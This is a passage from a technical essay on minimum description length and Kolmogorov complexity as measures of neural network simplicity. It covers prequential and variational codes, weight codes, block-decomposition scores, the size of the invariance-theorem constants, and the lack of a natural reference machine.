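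The length also depends on the order of the labels and on how often Alice and Bob retrain. For example, suppose Alice sends four labels, two 0s and two 1s. After k labels, of which j were 1s, she and Bob assign probability (j + 1)/(k + 2) to the next label being 1. If they update after every label, every order takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. If they instead send the first two labels at one bit each and update only once, after the second, the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 takes 6 bits, because both 1s had probability 1/4. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 takes 4 bits.

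In this example, order makes no difference if the prediction rule is updated after every label, because the rule is an exact Bayesian average. Ordinary network training isn't, so order can matter even if the network is retrained after every label. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier retrained after 10, 20 and 40 labels, doubling up to 40,960. Alice therefore encoded 20,480 labels, or 41% of the dataset, with a network trained on only the first 20,480 images. Retraining more often would have let her use better-trained networks for most of these labels, but would have required more computation. Blier and Ollivier didn't measure the effect of order.

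They did measure how much the early labels add to the codelength. A large network trained on a few hundred images can be confidently wrong and so do worse than guessing. The best VGG network did worse than the uniform code on roughly the first thousand labels, and its running total didn't fall below the uniform code's until about 5,000. To avoid this, Alice can encode each block of labels with whichever of four models does it best, one of which is the uniform code, and send Bob a few extra bits to tell him which one she used. This reduced the CIFAR-10 codelength from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits. Switching only between copies of the same network that had trained for different numbers of passes through the data gave 34.9 kbits. The final network reached 93.3% accuracy in each case, so nearly a quarter of the original codelength was due to how the code handled the early labels.

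### Two codes on the same probing tasks

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied variational and prequential codes to the same tasks. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word of a sentence by a vector at each of three layers. The vector at layer 0 depends only on the word itself, while those at layers 1 and 2 also depend on its context. To test how well a layer captures a linguistic property, such as part of speech, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the layer's vectors. Voita and Titov measured the codelength of the property labels when the sender and receiver both have the vectors. For comparison, they used a control task that gives every word a random tag, which a probe can only memorize.

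| ELMo layer | Part of speech, variational | Part of speech, prequential | Control, variational | Control, prequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163 | 173 | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | 85 | 96 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | 103 | 115 | 612 | 717 |

All lengths are in kbits. The prequential code is 6% to 17% longer than the variational code in every case, but both rank the six combinations of task and layer in the same order. At layer 0, both codes are shorter for the part-of-speech task than for the control task, which uses random tags, even though test accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on the part-of-speech task (93.7%). The variational method shows why the control labels take more bits, because it removes neurons that would take more bits to encode than they save. At layer 0, it left 33 and 49 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers for the part-of-speech task, and 214 and 137 for the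 control task.

This close agreement is surprising because Blier and Ollivier's variational code was about six times as long as their prequential code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10. Voita and Titov suggest that the difference may come from the variational method. Their prior encourages whole neurons to drop out, while Blier and Ollivier used a plain Gaussian prior. The tasks and networks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Still, "the variational code" is a family of codes, and results for one may not hold for another.

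In a second experiment, Voita and Titov used seven language tasks and added a version of ELMo with random weights above layer 0. They concluded that the codes agree, and for most comparisons they do. The clearest exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. With the variational code, layer 2 of the random model gave a shorter description length than layer 2 of the trained one, 54.3 kbits against 56.8. With the prequential code, the trained layer gave the shorter length, 55 kbits against 65. Layer 0 took 57.4 kbits with the variational code, more than the random layers, and 60 kbits with the prequential code, less than the random layers.

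Layers 1 and 2 of the trained model also swap ranks on two tasks, though by smaller margins. In named entity recognition, layer 1 had the shorter description length under the variational code (27 kbits against 30), and layer 2 had the shorter one under the prequential code (26 against 27). In classifying relations between words, layer 1 was again ahead under the variational code (8.0 kbits against 8.4) and layer 2 under the prequential code (8.6 against 8.8). Differences this small could be due to chance. Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech measurements with five random seeds and found the layers well separated, but those layers differed by much more.

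These reversals are between representations, not networks. Each length is computed from a layer's vectors and a probe, and the two codes train that probe differently. The results therefore don't show how the codes would rank two probes that are already trained.

### Weights as fractions

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because it scores the same finished networks with three measures. The networks are small recurrent ones, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next symbol. The strings came from artificial languages whose exact probabilities the researchers knew. In one, aⁿbⁿ, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. Another, Toy English, has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

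Their code describes a network's units, connections and activation functions, and writes each weight as a sign and a fraction, with the numerator and denominator each in a prefix code. A simple prefix code writes an integer's number of binary digits in unary, then a separator, then the digits, so an integer with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits. Including the sign, the weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes 13 bits, and 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57. Common penalties on weight size rank these two weights in the opposite order. The L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values, is about 4.5 times as large for 0.1 as for 0.02234, and the L2 penalty, which adds up squares, is about 20 times as large.

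Abudy and colleagues tested which networks score best under each measure. They started with a network that already solved the task, kept its architecture fixed, and used a genetic algorithm to mutate its weights and biases over many generations. The algorithm kept networks with a low sum of data codelength and one of the three measures. The test gap is the percentage by which the codelength of the test strings exceeds the best possible value. Dyck-1 is the language of correctly nested brackets.

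| Language | Measure used for selection | Fraction code, bits | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | Fraction code | 139 | 7.00 | 15.00 | 0.1% |
| aⁿbⁿ | L1 | 217 | 3.96 | 5.43 | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿ | L2 | 268 | 4.57 | 4.38 | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1 | Fraction code | 113 | 6.00 | 10.00 | 0.1% |
| Dyck-1 | L1 | 259 | 6.62 | 8.33 | 1.1% |
| Dyck-1 | L2 | 408 | 7.66 | 5.27 | 1.2% |
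| Toy English | Fraction code | 552 | 31.00 | 51.00 | 0.8% |
| Toy English | L1 | 1,491 | 27.69 | 22.46 | 12.7% |
| Toy English | L2 | 1,704 | 29.66 | 19.56 | 39.3% |

The three networks for each language have the same architecture, so the sums of their absolute and squared weights rank them as Laplace and Gaussian codes centred at 0 would, apart from rounding. For aⁿbⁿ, each measure is lowest for the network selected with it, so any two measures rank at least one pair of networks in opposite orders. But all three networks predict new strings almost perfectly, so these differences in ranking don't matter for generalization in this case.

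Different codes rank the networks differently in Toy English. The network selected by the fraction code is the most complex of the three by either sum, yet its test gap is by far the smallest. Compared with that network, the L1 network encodes the training strings in 51 fewer bits, but its weights take 939 more bits to write as fractions. Abudy and colleagues explain that a penalty on size allows a small weight to store information about the training data in its later digits without increasing the penalty. The fraction code needs extra bits to write those digits.

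Some features of the experiment favour the fraction code. Four of the six starting networks, including those for aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-1, came from earlier searches that had used this kind of code, so a search under the same code began at or near its goal. The Toy English network was built by hand, and the search under the fraction code shortened it from 870 bits to 552. The L1 and L2 networks for Toy English gave some correct next symbols a probability of zero, which would make the codelength infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with 10⁻¹⁰. A different small number would have changed the size of the large percentage gaps on the test set, although a network that rules out correct sentences is wrong whichever number is used.

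A weakness of this code is that small changes to the weights can make them take many more bits. Abudy and colleagues started with a network that solved aⁿbⁿ and whose weights took 274 bits. They trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, for 1,000 passes through the data without any penalty. The weights then took 5,524 bits, 20 times as many, while the test gap went from 0.1% to 0.2%. Gradient descent had moved the weights slightly away from simple fractions, which take few bits to encode. Most of the added length describes digits that hardly affect the predictions, and Alice could avoid much of it by rounding the weights before she encodes them.

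Abudy and colleagues chose to write weights as fractions, which they say reflects "an intuitive notion of simplicity". They rejected plain binary notation partly because 1/10 has no exact binary form, so a code based on it would treat 1/8 as simple but not 1/10. They also chose which building blocks were available for each language. Networks for Dyck-2, which has two kinds of brackets, could use units that multiply their inputs and an activation function that takes remainders after division by 3. A network that uses such an operation has a short description if the code names the operation directly. Otherwise, Alice would have to describe it in terms of simpler parts, if the available parts could express it at all.

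### Complexity scores for trained weights

Other studies leave the training labels aside and score the weights as a pattern of bits. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, studied networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. They cut each weight matrix into blocks of 4 × 4 weights and compared two scores. One is the entropy of the blocks, which depends only on how often each block occurs. The other, the block decomposition method, adds

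c(r) + log₂ n(r)

for each distinct block r, where n(r) is the number of times it occurs and c(r) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. The estimates come from a table that researchers made by running huge numbers of very small Turing machines and counting how often each block appeared as output. Common outputs get low values. If a matrix repeats one block throughout, its entropy is zero whatever the block looks like, but its block-decomposition score depends on whether that block is itself regular.

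Sakabe and colleagues trained up to 200 networks of each of five sizes on shrunken MNIST images. The block decomposition and entropy scores both fell along with the training loss. For the smallest networks, the correlation with the loss was between 0.72 and 0.81 for block decomposition and between 0.45 and 0.53 for entropy (95% confidence intervals). For the largest, the correlations were about 0.91 for block decomposition and 0.86 for entropy. Sakabe and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in larger networks to the growing number of repeated blocks, which makes block decomposition behave more like entropy.

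They also report rank correlations between each score and the training loss, which depend only on the order of the values. If both scores had put the stages of training in the same order, these correlations would have been equal. For the second-smallest networks, the intervals were 0.74 to 0.81 for block decomposition and 0.55 to 0.66 for entropy, so the two scores must have ordered some stages differently. This comparison covers stages in the training of one kind of network, and it doesn't use test error. A control experiment used random images and labels, so the networks could only memorize. Both scores still fell with the loss, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so a falling score alone doesn't indicate that a network will generalize.

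Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, extended block decomposition to ordinary weights. They rounded each weight to eight bits, put the bits from each position into a separate binary matrix, and added up the matrices' scores. They then trained four networks, with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, on increasing numbers of clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. As the training set grew and test accuracy rose, the new score fell. Two older measures of the same networks, the size of a file compressed with gzip and block decomposition of the weights' signs, showed no meaningful relation to learning.

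The three measures gave different results for the same networks, but they didn't all use the same version of the weights. Gzip compressed the original weights, the new method scored rounded ones, and the older form of block decomposition used only their signs. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues point out that many different networks have the same signs. The measures may therefore disagree because of what each method discarded before measuring.

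The layout of the weights also affects the score. A convolutional layer stores its weights in a four-dimensional array, which must be flattened into a matrix before being cut into blocks. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, a layout that separated the weights of each filter raised the score, expressed as a percentage of the score of random weights, by up to 12.5 percentage points. The same change raised the score of ViT-B/16, an image classifier with few convolutional weights, by at most 0.2 points. Layouts that kept each filter's weights together changed the scores by at most 1.6 points. Rearranging the weights without changing their values could therefore reverse the order of two networks with close scores.

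Block-decomposition scores are also not codelengths in the sense used here. If a matrix has 500 blocks of one pattern and 500 of another, the blocks can be arranged in about 2^995 ways, and every arrangement gets the same score, which is the two table values plus about 18 bits (2·log₂ 500). If the table values add up to 60 bits, for example, the score is 78 bits, but a prefix code can give at most 2^78 objects a codeword that short. The score leaves out the information Bob would need to put the blocks in the right places. It may still be a useful indicator of structure, but it can't replace L(h) in the Occam bound. Gzip files don't have this problem, because the receiver can recover the original exactly.

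A related study, Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*, compared block decomposition with the number of bits needed for storage. Their method divides a network's weights into short blocks and forces each block to be one of k shared patterns, called motifs. With n weights in m blocks of s weights, at q bits per weight, storage takes

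k·s·q + m·⌈log₂ k⌉

bits, plus a constant, instead of n·q. The first term pays for the list of motifs, and the second says which motif goes where. This is a usable code for the weights, since Bob can rebuild the network from it.

On ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, storage size and block-decomposition score ranked one pair of networks in opposite orders. The network that used 4 bits per weight was slightly simpler by storage, at 8.00 times smaller than the original 32-bit format, compared with 7.94 times for the network that used motifs of two weights. But the motif network was simpler by block decomposition, with a score at 57% of its value before training, compared with 74% for the 4-bit network. The 4-bit network was much more accurate, at 91.8% against 81.5%. On Tiny-ViT, a larger classifier, the block-decomposition score stayed at 100% for all four motif networks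 with blocks of two weights, while their accuracy ranged from 72% to 87%. Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues regard the score as uninformative for networks of that size.

### How common are reversals?

Plausible codes sometimes rank the same trained networks differently, and between some codes reversals can be more common than agreement. With the architecture fixed, Abudy and colleagues selected three networks for each of six languages, which gives 18 pairs of networks trained on the same language. By a rough count from their results, the fraction code and the sum of squared weights put 16 of these pairs in opposite orders. The fraction code and the sum of absolute weights disagree on 8 pairs, and the two sums also disagree with each other on 8.

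These counts are weak evidence of how often reversals would occur in networks chosen some other way. Each network came from a search that favoured low values of one of the three measures, which makes disagreement likely. The networks are also tiny, and each search used a single random seed. Two file compressors in the previous section ranked two versions of a larger network in opposite orders, but those versions were nearly identical.

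A better test would start with ordinarily trained networks with varied architectures and settings, selected without reference to any code. Researchers would compute each network's description length under several genuine codes, choosing a sensible weight precision for each. For a prequential code, they would also need to keep the training procedure and vary the order of the data. Repeated runs would show which differences exceed chance. The most important pairs would be networks that fit the training labels about equally well but differ in test error, because reversing their ranking would change which one should generalize better according to the description-length account. None of the studies described here makes that comparison for full-size networks.

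## How large are the constants in the invariance theorem?

The codes in the previous section could disagree about the same networks because each exploits only certain patterns. Kolmogorov complexity exploits every pattern that a program can express, so it might leave less room for disagreement. It still depends on the reference machine, but Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes that "any universal computer gives roughly the same measure". The invariance theorem makes this precise. For any two universal machines M and N, there is a number c such that

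|K_M(x) − K_N(x)| ≤ c

for every x, where K_M(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on M. The theorem gives no value for c. For a training set of ordinary size, that value determines whether the theorem is of any use.

Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found the theorem independently in the 1960s, and its proof is short. Since M is universal, it can run an interpreter for N. Given this interpreter followed by any program for N, M produces the same output that N would. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program for x on N therefore gives a program for x on M, so K_M(x) is at most K_N(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. An interpreter for M that runs on N gives the same inequality with the machines swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

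M must also be able to tell where the interpreter ends and the program begins. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, number all possible machines and refer to machine number e by e zeros followed by a 1, so machine 1,000,000 takes 1,000,001 bits. They also describe a shorter code, which writes the number in binary, inserts a zero before each digit and marks the end with a 1. Machine 1,000,000 then takes 41 bits. Either code is enough to prove the theorem, but the resulting constants are very different.

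The theorem also holds when both machines receive some information for free, such as the images that Alice and Bob share.

### What the theorem guarantees about rankings

Suppose x is simpler than y on machine M. Let a be the length of an interpreter for M that runs on N, and b the length of an interpreter for N that runs on M. Then

K_N(x) ≤ K_M(x) + a and K_N(y) ≥ K_M(y) − b.

The theorem guarantees that x is also simpler on N only if the gap on M, K_M(y) − K_M(x), is larger than a + b. With a smaller gap, the ranking may well stay the same, but it could reverse. For example, if a is 300 bits and b is 500 bits, and x takes 2,000 bits on M while y takes 2,700, then on N x could take as many as 2,300 bits and y as few as 2,200. If y instead takes 2,900 bits on M, it takes at least 2,400 on N, so x remains simpler.

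### How long real interpreters are

Kolmogorov discussed the constants in his 1965 paper, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote. He doubted that anyone could single out one machine "without explicit arbitrariness", but he supposed that reasonable choices would give estimates differing by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". His example was the text of *War and Peace*. The novel has roughly three million characters, or six million bits at two bits per character, so a difference of 500 bits would be less than 0.01% of the total.

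Kolmogorov offered this as a supposition, and later work on very small languages partly supports it. The best-known of these languages is binary lambda calculus, which Tromp (2006) described in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*. Its programs consist only of function definitions, function applications and variables. A definition begins with 00, an application begins with 01, and a variable is a row of ones followed by a zero. Tromp's later summary, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, gives a 232-bit universal machine written in the language itself, and he has since written one of 170 bits.

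These figures show how compactly the language can express an interpreter, but comparing machines requires an interpreter for a different language. Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, takes 829 bits in a version of binary lambda calculus that reads bytes. He leaves writing an interpreter for binary lambda calculus in Brainfuck as an exercise "for die-hard Brainfuck programmers". Its length would be the second term in the sum a + b.

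On ordinary computers, interpreters for binary lambda calculus are longer. The IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, lists one that takes 650 bytes of C, or 5,200 bits. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) presents one of 3,064 bits that runs directly on common processors under Linux. Neither figure includes the C compiler, the processor or the operating system, all of which Alice and Bob would have to share.

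Interpreting a large language on a small one takes far more bits. LambdaLisp, an interpreter for a full-featured version of Lisp, takes 163,654 bits of binary lambda calculus. A reasonable round figure for a compact interpreter of an everyday scripting language is 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, after compression. Lua, which is small by design, compiles to a few hundred kilobytes before compression, and Python to several megabytes. A ranking guarantee depends on both interpreters, so the longer one largely determines it, even if the other takes only a few thousand bits.

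All these lengths are upper bounds on the true constants. Shorter interpreters may exist, and much of an ordinary interpreter handles error messages and other features that the proof doesn't need. Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" is therefore realistic for pairs of minimal languages, but nobody has shown that it holds for the languages people use to write training programs.

### Machines built to order

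The constant has no upper limit over all possible machines. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that if x is simpler than y on one universal machine M, someone can build another, N, on which y is simpler. The construction is the same as for the tailored code with one favourite network. If the input starts with 0, N outputs y. If it starts with 1, N runs M on the rest of the input. N is universal because it can run every program for M with one extra bit. On N, y takes 1 bit and x takes K_M(x) + 1 bits, so the order is reversed.

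In this example, the interpreter for M that runs on N is a single 1. The interpreter for N that runs on M has to contain y in some form. By the theorem, K_M(y) is at most 1 + b, so b is at least K_M(y) − 1. We can therefore make b as large as we like by choosing a more complex y. If y is a list of 50,000 random labels in ten categories, b is about 166,000 bits.

A similar construction can lengthen the shortest description of a simple object. Suppose a machine runs M on any input that follows a 1, but prints nothing if the output would be all zeros. It also runs M on any input that follows 1,000 zeros, without this restriction. The machine is still universal, but its shortest description of a string of zeros is 999 bits longer than it would be if the restriction were removed.

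Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) conclude in *LT²C²* that for any given sequence, some machine makes it minimally complex. A short self-interpreter doesn't rule out such machines. Lynn shows this in *Combinator Golf* for languages whose programs combine a few basic functions. Adding a basic function that decodes and runs programs, and giving it a one-bit name, gives the language a 1-bit self-interpreter. Lynn excludes this by allowing only basic functions about as simple as the standard ones, and the self-interpreter then takes 236 bits. That restriction is a judgement about which machines are reasonable, and any argument for a particular machine has to defend such a judgement.

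### The constants in the Occam bound

If we use Kolmogorov complexity as the codelength L(h) in the Occam bound, the theorem guarantees only that changing the reference machine increases L(h) by no more than a constant of c bits. Because L(h) is under a square root in the bound, adding c bits widens the margin most for networks that were already very simple. The margin widens by at most √(c ln 2 / 2n). The table uses n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, and all margins are in percentage points.

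| Constant, bits | Example | Most it can add to a margin | Margin for a 1,000-bit network (8.3 without the constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| 829 | Brainfuck in binary lambda calculus | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | Round figure | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| 3,064 | Binary lambda calculus on a common processor | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| 163,654 | LambdaLisp | 106.5 | 106.8 |
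| 800,000 | Scripting language, compressed | 235.5 | 235.6 |

A constant of 300 bits therefore adds at most about 5 percentage points to the bound on the error rate, and one of 1,000 bits adds at most about 8. The bound remains informative in both cases. With either of the two largest constants, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information about any network. For networks with no training errors, small constants have less effect on the sharper bound, in which the margin is proportional to L(h)/n. They add 0.4 percentage points for 300 bits and 1.4 for 1,000 bits, but 800,000 bits still push the bound above 100%.

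The CIFAR-10 training labels take Alice about 166,000 bits to send without any network, so an 800,000-bit constant is nearly five times as long as her whole message. A machine with all the training labels built in could differ in description length from one without them by less than this constant, so the theorem can't be used to tell the two machines apart.

Some comparisons hold even when the constant is fairly large. The prequential code sends the true CIFAR-10 labels in about 45,000 bits, so on a machine M their complexity, given the images, is at most 45,000 bits plus the length of the training program. Random labels take almost exactly 166,000 bits on any machine fixed before they are drawn, so no interpreter length is added for them. The true labels therefore remain simpler on another machine N as long as N's interpreter for M and the training program together take less than about 120,000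 bits. Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits are far below this limit, and the 800,000-bit interpreter is far above it. With small reference machines, the constant is therefore too small to reverse the comparison between true and random labels, but it could reverse a difference of a few hundred bits between two networks.

### Trillions of tokens

Language models train on far more data. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and Alice can use its predictions to send them at 3 bits each. The data then take 30 trillion bits, and an 800,000-bit constant is about one part in 37 million of that. The Occam bound assumes independent examples, and tokens from the same document are not independent, so counting documents is safer. At 1,000 tokens per document, there are 10 billion documents, and the constant adds at most 0.5 percentage points to a bound on an error rate per document.

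The constant also matters little when we compare models whose predictions of the text differ noticeably. If one model saves a thousandth of a bit per token compared with another, it saves 10 billion bits over 10 trillion tokens. Two interpreters of 800,000 bits each add up to only 1.6 million bits, so they can't reverse that advantage.

More data don't help if two models predict the training data equally well. Suppose they give identical probabilities for all 10 trillion training tokens and differ only on inputs that don't occur in the training data. The data then have the same codelength under both models, and only the descriptions of the models differ in length. This difference might be a few hundred bits, for example if one model follows a rule everywhere and the other follows it with an exception. Doubling the text wouldn't change this difference unless the new text included inputs on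 which the models disagree. These are also the cases where a simplicity account of generalization has the most to explain, because the training data alone can't be used to choose between the models.

The choice between M and N can matter for rare patterns. Suppose a rule applies once in every billion tokens and saves 3 bits each time, or 30,000 bits over the whole training set. If describing the rule takes 20,000 bits on M, a model that includes it has the shorter total by 10,000 bits. On N the description might take 40,000 bits, so the model without the rule would have the shorter total. The theorem allows this 20,000-bit difference between M and N, which is tiny compared with the 30 trillion bits of data.

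### Codes that are not universal

The theorem concerns the lengths of shortest programs on universal machines. None of the practical codes in the previous two sections is a universal machine, so only half of the theorem applies to them. If a code has a decoder that runs on M, then K_M(x) is at most the codelength of x plus the length of the decoder. No constant limits how far the codelength can exceed K_M(x), so two practical codes can also differ by any amount.

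The two weight priors from the earlier example show how such differences grow. For networks A and B, with 100 weights each, the Gaussian prior made B simpler by 54 bits and the Laplace prior made A simpler by 58. If we build one larger network from 1,000 copies of A and another from 1,000 copies of B, the Gaussian prior favours the one built from B by about 54,000 bits and the Laplace prior favours the one built from A by about 58,000, so the disagreement grows in proportion to the number of weights. A finer grid likewise shifts the comparison between two networks in proportion to their difference in size.

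File compressors have this problem too. Tromp gives a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones, for which gzip needs 344 bits and a similar compressor, bzip2, needs 352. These differences are small, but gzip's format can't shrink a file by more than a factor of about 1,000, so a file of eight billion ones takes it nearly eight million bits. A program that prints the same file needs only a few dozen bits more than Tromp's, to state the larger number of ones.

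Gzip cannot compress some data that a short program can generate. Romano and colleagues note that a program of about log₂ n bits can produce the first n binary digits of π. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues explain in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) that popular compressors exploit only statistical regularities, such as repeated strings. The digits of π appear to have none, so their compressed length stays close to n bits.

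A small gzip file therefore shows that an object is simple, apart from the length of the decompressor, but a large file doesn't show that the object is complex. One network's weights may compress to a smaller gzip file than another's even if the shortest program that produces them is longer. No general method can check this, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. A code for networks must be universal by design to have a guarantee like the theorem's. Shaw and colleagues have constructed such codes for transformers.

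### Short strings and small Turing machines

Even the smallest known interpreters are far longer than a string of a dozen bits, so some researchers have tested by experiment how much the choice of machine matters. They rely on the coding theorem, under which −log₂ m(s) differs from the string's complexity K(s) by at most a constant, where m(s) is the probability that a universal machine fed with random bits outputs s. The coding theorem method, which also supplied the table behind block decomposition, replaces m(s) with the frequency of s among the outputs of all machines of some small size.

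Delahaye and Zenil compared the 4,096 two-state, two-symbol Turing machines with the 256 elementary cellular automata in this way. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its own and its two neighbours' current values. Delahaye and Zenil grouped each string with its mirror image and with the strings obtained by swapping zeros and ones, since these should be equally complex. They measured the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was 1 for strings of two or three bits, fell to 0.44 for six bits, and was about 0.8 for nine to twelve bits.

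These correlations show agreement between two quite different kinds of machine, but also many reversals. The comparison covered few of the longer strings, with only 11 of the 1,056 groups at length 12 included. Delahaye and Zenil conjecture that the two lists converge as the machines grow, but have not proved it.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, went on to study all of the roughly 26.6 trillion Turing machines with five states. They used symmetries and detected many machines that would never stop, which let them finish in 18 days on 25 processors. They cut each run off at 500 steps. In a test on 12.3 billion machines with a limit of 5,000 steps, only 50 halted after step 500, so the cutoff probably lost very little. The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including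 every string of up to 11 bits.

The results were close to those from four-state machines, which had produced 1,832 strings. The four-state frequencies accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the five-state ones, and the rank correlation was 0.93. Some pairs still swapped places, even among six-bit strings, such as 000100 and 101001. Part of the agreement comes from length alone, because shorter strings are generally more frequent in both lists. The two sets of machines also follow the same conventions for reading, writing and stopping. The experiment therefore shows that the estimates are stable when the machines get larger, which is a weaker result than stability across different kinds of machine.

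The invariance theorem can't explain this stability. The rarest string in the five-state list had a frequency of about one in a billion, which corresponds to 30 bits, so all the estimates lie between 0 and 30 bits. Even constants of 170 bits would allow the strings to be ranked in any order. The agreement is an empirical fact about small machines with simple rules, and it suggests that machines nobody designed to favour particular strings disagree much less than the theorem allows. Nobody has extended this finding to anything as long as a network's weights.

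Romano and colleagues instead used a small, non-universal language, with operations such as printing and repeating, in which a computer can quickly find the shortest description. In this language, the sequences people produced when trying to be random were simpler than those from a pseudorandom number generator. Romano and colleagues also found that a version of the language fitted to some of a person's sequences predicted that person's later ones better than an average version did.

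## Is there a natural choice of reference machine?

The invariance theorem applies equally to all universal machines, including those built to give a chosen object a short description. Kolmogorov complexity therefore provides a canonical code only if some further argument singles out one machine. That argument could be based on the machine's size, how easily other machines can simulate it, or how well it matches what we already know.

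### The smallest machine

Choosing the smallest universal machine would exclude one with a particular network built in, because storing the network makes the machine larger. But size depends on how we describe machines. We can count a Turing machine's states, symbols or instruction-table entries, or the bits of an interpreter written in binary lambda calculus. The same machine may not be the smallest by every measure.

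*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) gives a general version of this objection. Suppose we measure each language's complexity by the length of its interpreter in a default language, D. D needs no interpreter, so it comes out simplest. If we make another language, A, the default, then A comes out simplest for the same reason. Every language is simplest by its own measure, so we have to pick a default before we can compare them.

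Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider the weaker requirement that the chosen machine and some reference machine U each have a short interpreter for the other. This rules out tailored machines, but they point out that someone still has to choose U. Even if U is a minimal language, the remaining machines could rank two networks with similar description lengths differently.

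### Machines that simulate each other

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the choice by averaging over all universal machines. He wanted to give natural machines more weight than contrived ones, and noticed that contrived machines are hard to simulate. Let "nice" be an ordinary universal machine, and let "bad" be the same machine with an added one-bit program that outputs a particular string of a million random bits. Like the machines built to order in the previous section, "bad" can simulate "nice" after reading a single 1, while "nice" must read about a million bits to simulate "bad".

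Müller turned this into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one bit, the way it treats the rest of its input defines another machine. For example, the machine bad becomes the machine nice after reading a 1. The walk picks a random bit at each step, but never moves to a machine that isn't universal. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging a string's probability over all machines with these weights would give a complexity that didn't depend on a particular choice of machine.

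Müller proved that the walk has no stable long-run distribution over machines. He constructed a series of universal machines M₁, M₂, … in which Mᵢ reads i bits, turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of moving on to the next machine is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 1 − 2^(−i) in general. The product of these chances is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least this chance of following the series forever and never returning. Because every universal machine can lead to every other, the walk's long-run share of time at each machine is zero.

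The walk does settle into stable weights on some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one fixed universal machine whenever a certain word appears in the input. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, and the weights depend on that choice. Duersch and Catanach likewise report a unique prior over an ensemble of interpreters. That is compatible with Müller's result if the ensemble is fixed beforehand, but then someone has to choose the ensemble instead of the machine.

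Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Applying a computable one-to-one relabelling of strings to every machine's output doesn't change how the machines simulate each other, so the random walk behaves the same way on the relabelled machines. In the set of all universal machines, relabelling can turn any string into infinitely many others, which would all need the same probability. That probability would have to be zero, because the total can't exceed 1. If a restricted set of machines has stable weights, so does its relabelled version, but the probabilities go to different strings.

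Müller illustrates relabelling with a box of gas, whose state we could write down by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. A network's weights can likewise be stored in many file formats, and a computable relabelling converts one into another. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on the reference machine must fail, because there is no way to tell which format is right. His theorems cover only his own construction, and the extension to all others is an informal argument. The argument is good, but it doesn't establish how large the ambiguity is. A relabelling that a 100-bit program can carry out and reverse changes complexities by about 100 bits at most. To exclude relabellings that need longer programs, we would again have to say which ones are reasonable.

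### The machine as prior knowledge

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, one of the three discoverers of the invariance theorem, proposed a way of predicting data. His method feeds random bits to a universal machine and assigns each string x the probability that the output begins with x. Strings with short programs get high probabilities. He first regarded the dependence on the machine as a flaw, but later treated the choice of machine as the proper place for prior knowledge. Someone who expects photographs, for instance, can choose a machine on which programs for edges and textures are short. On this view, there is no reason to want a machine free of assumptions, because prediction is impossible without them.

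Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, discuss putting prior knowledge at the start of the data instead of building it into the machine, so that any machine processes it before making predictions. The more relevant information we put there, the less the choice of machine matters.

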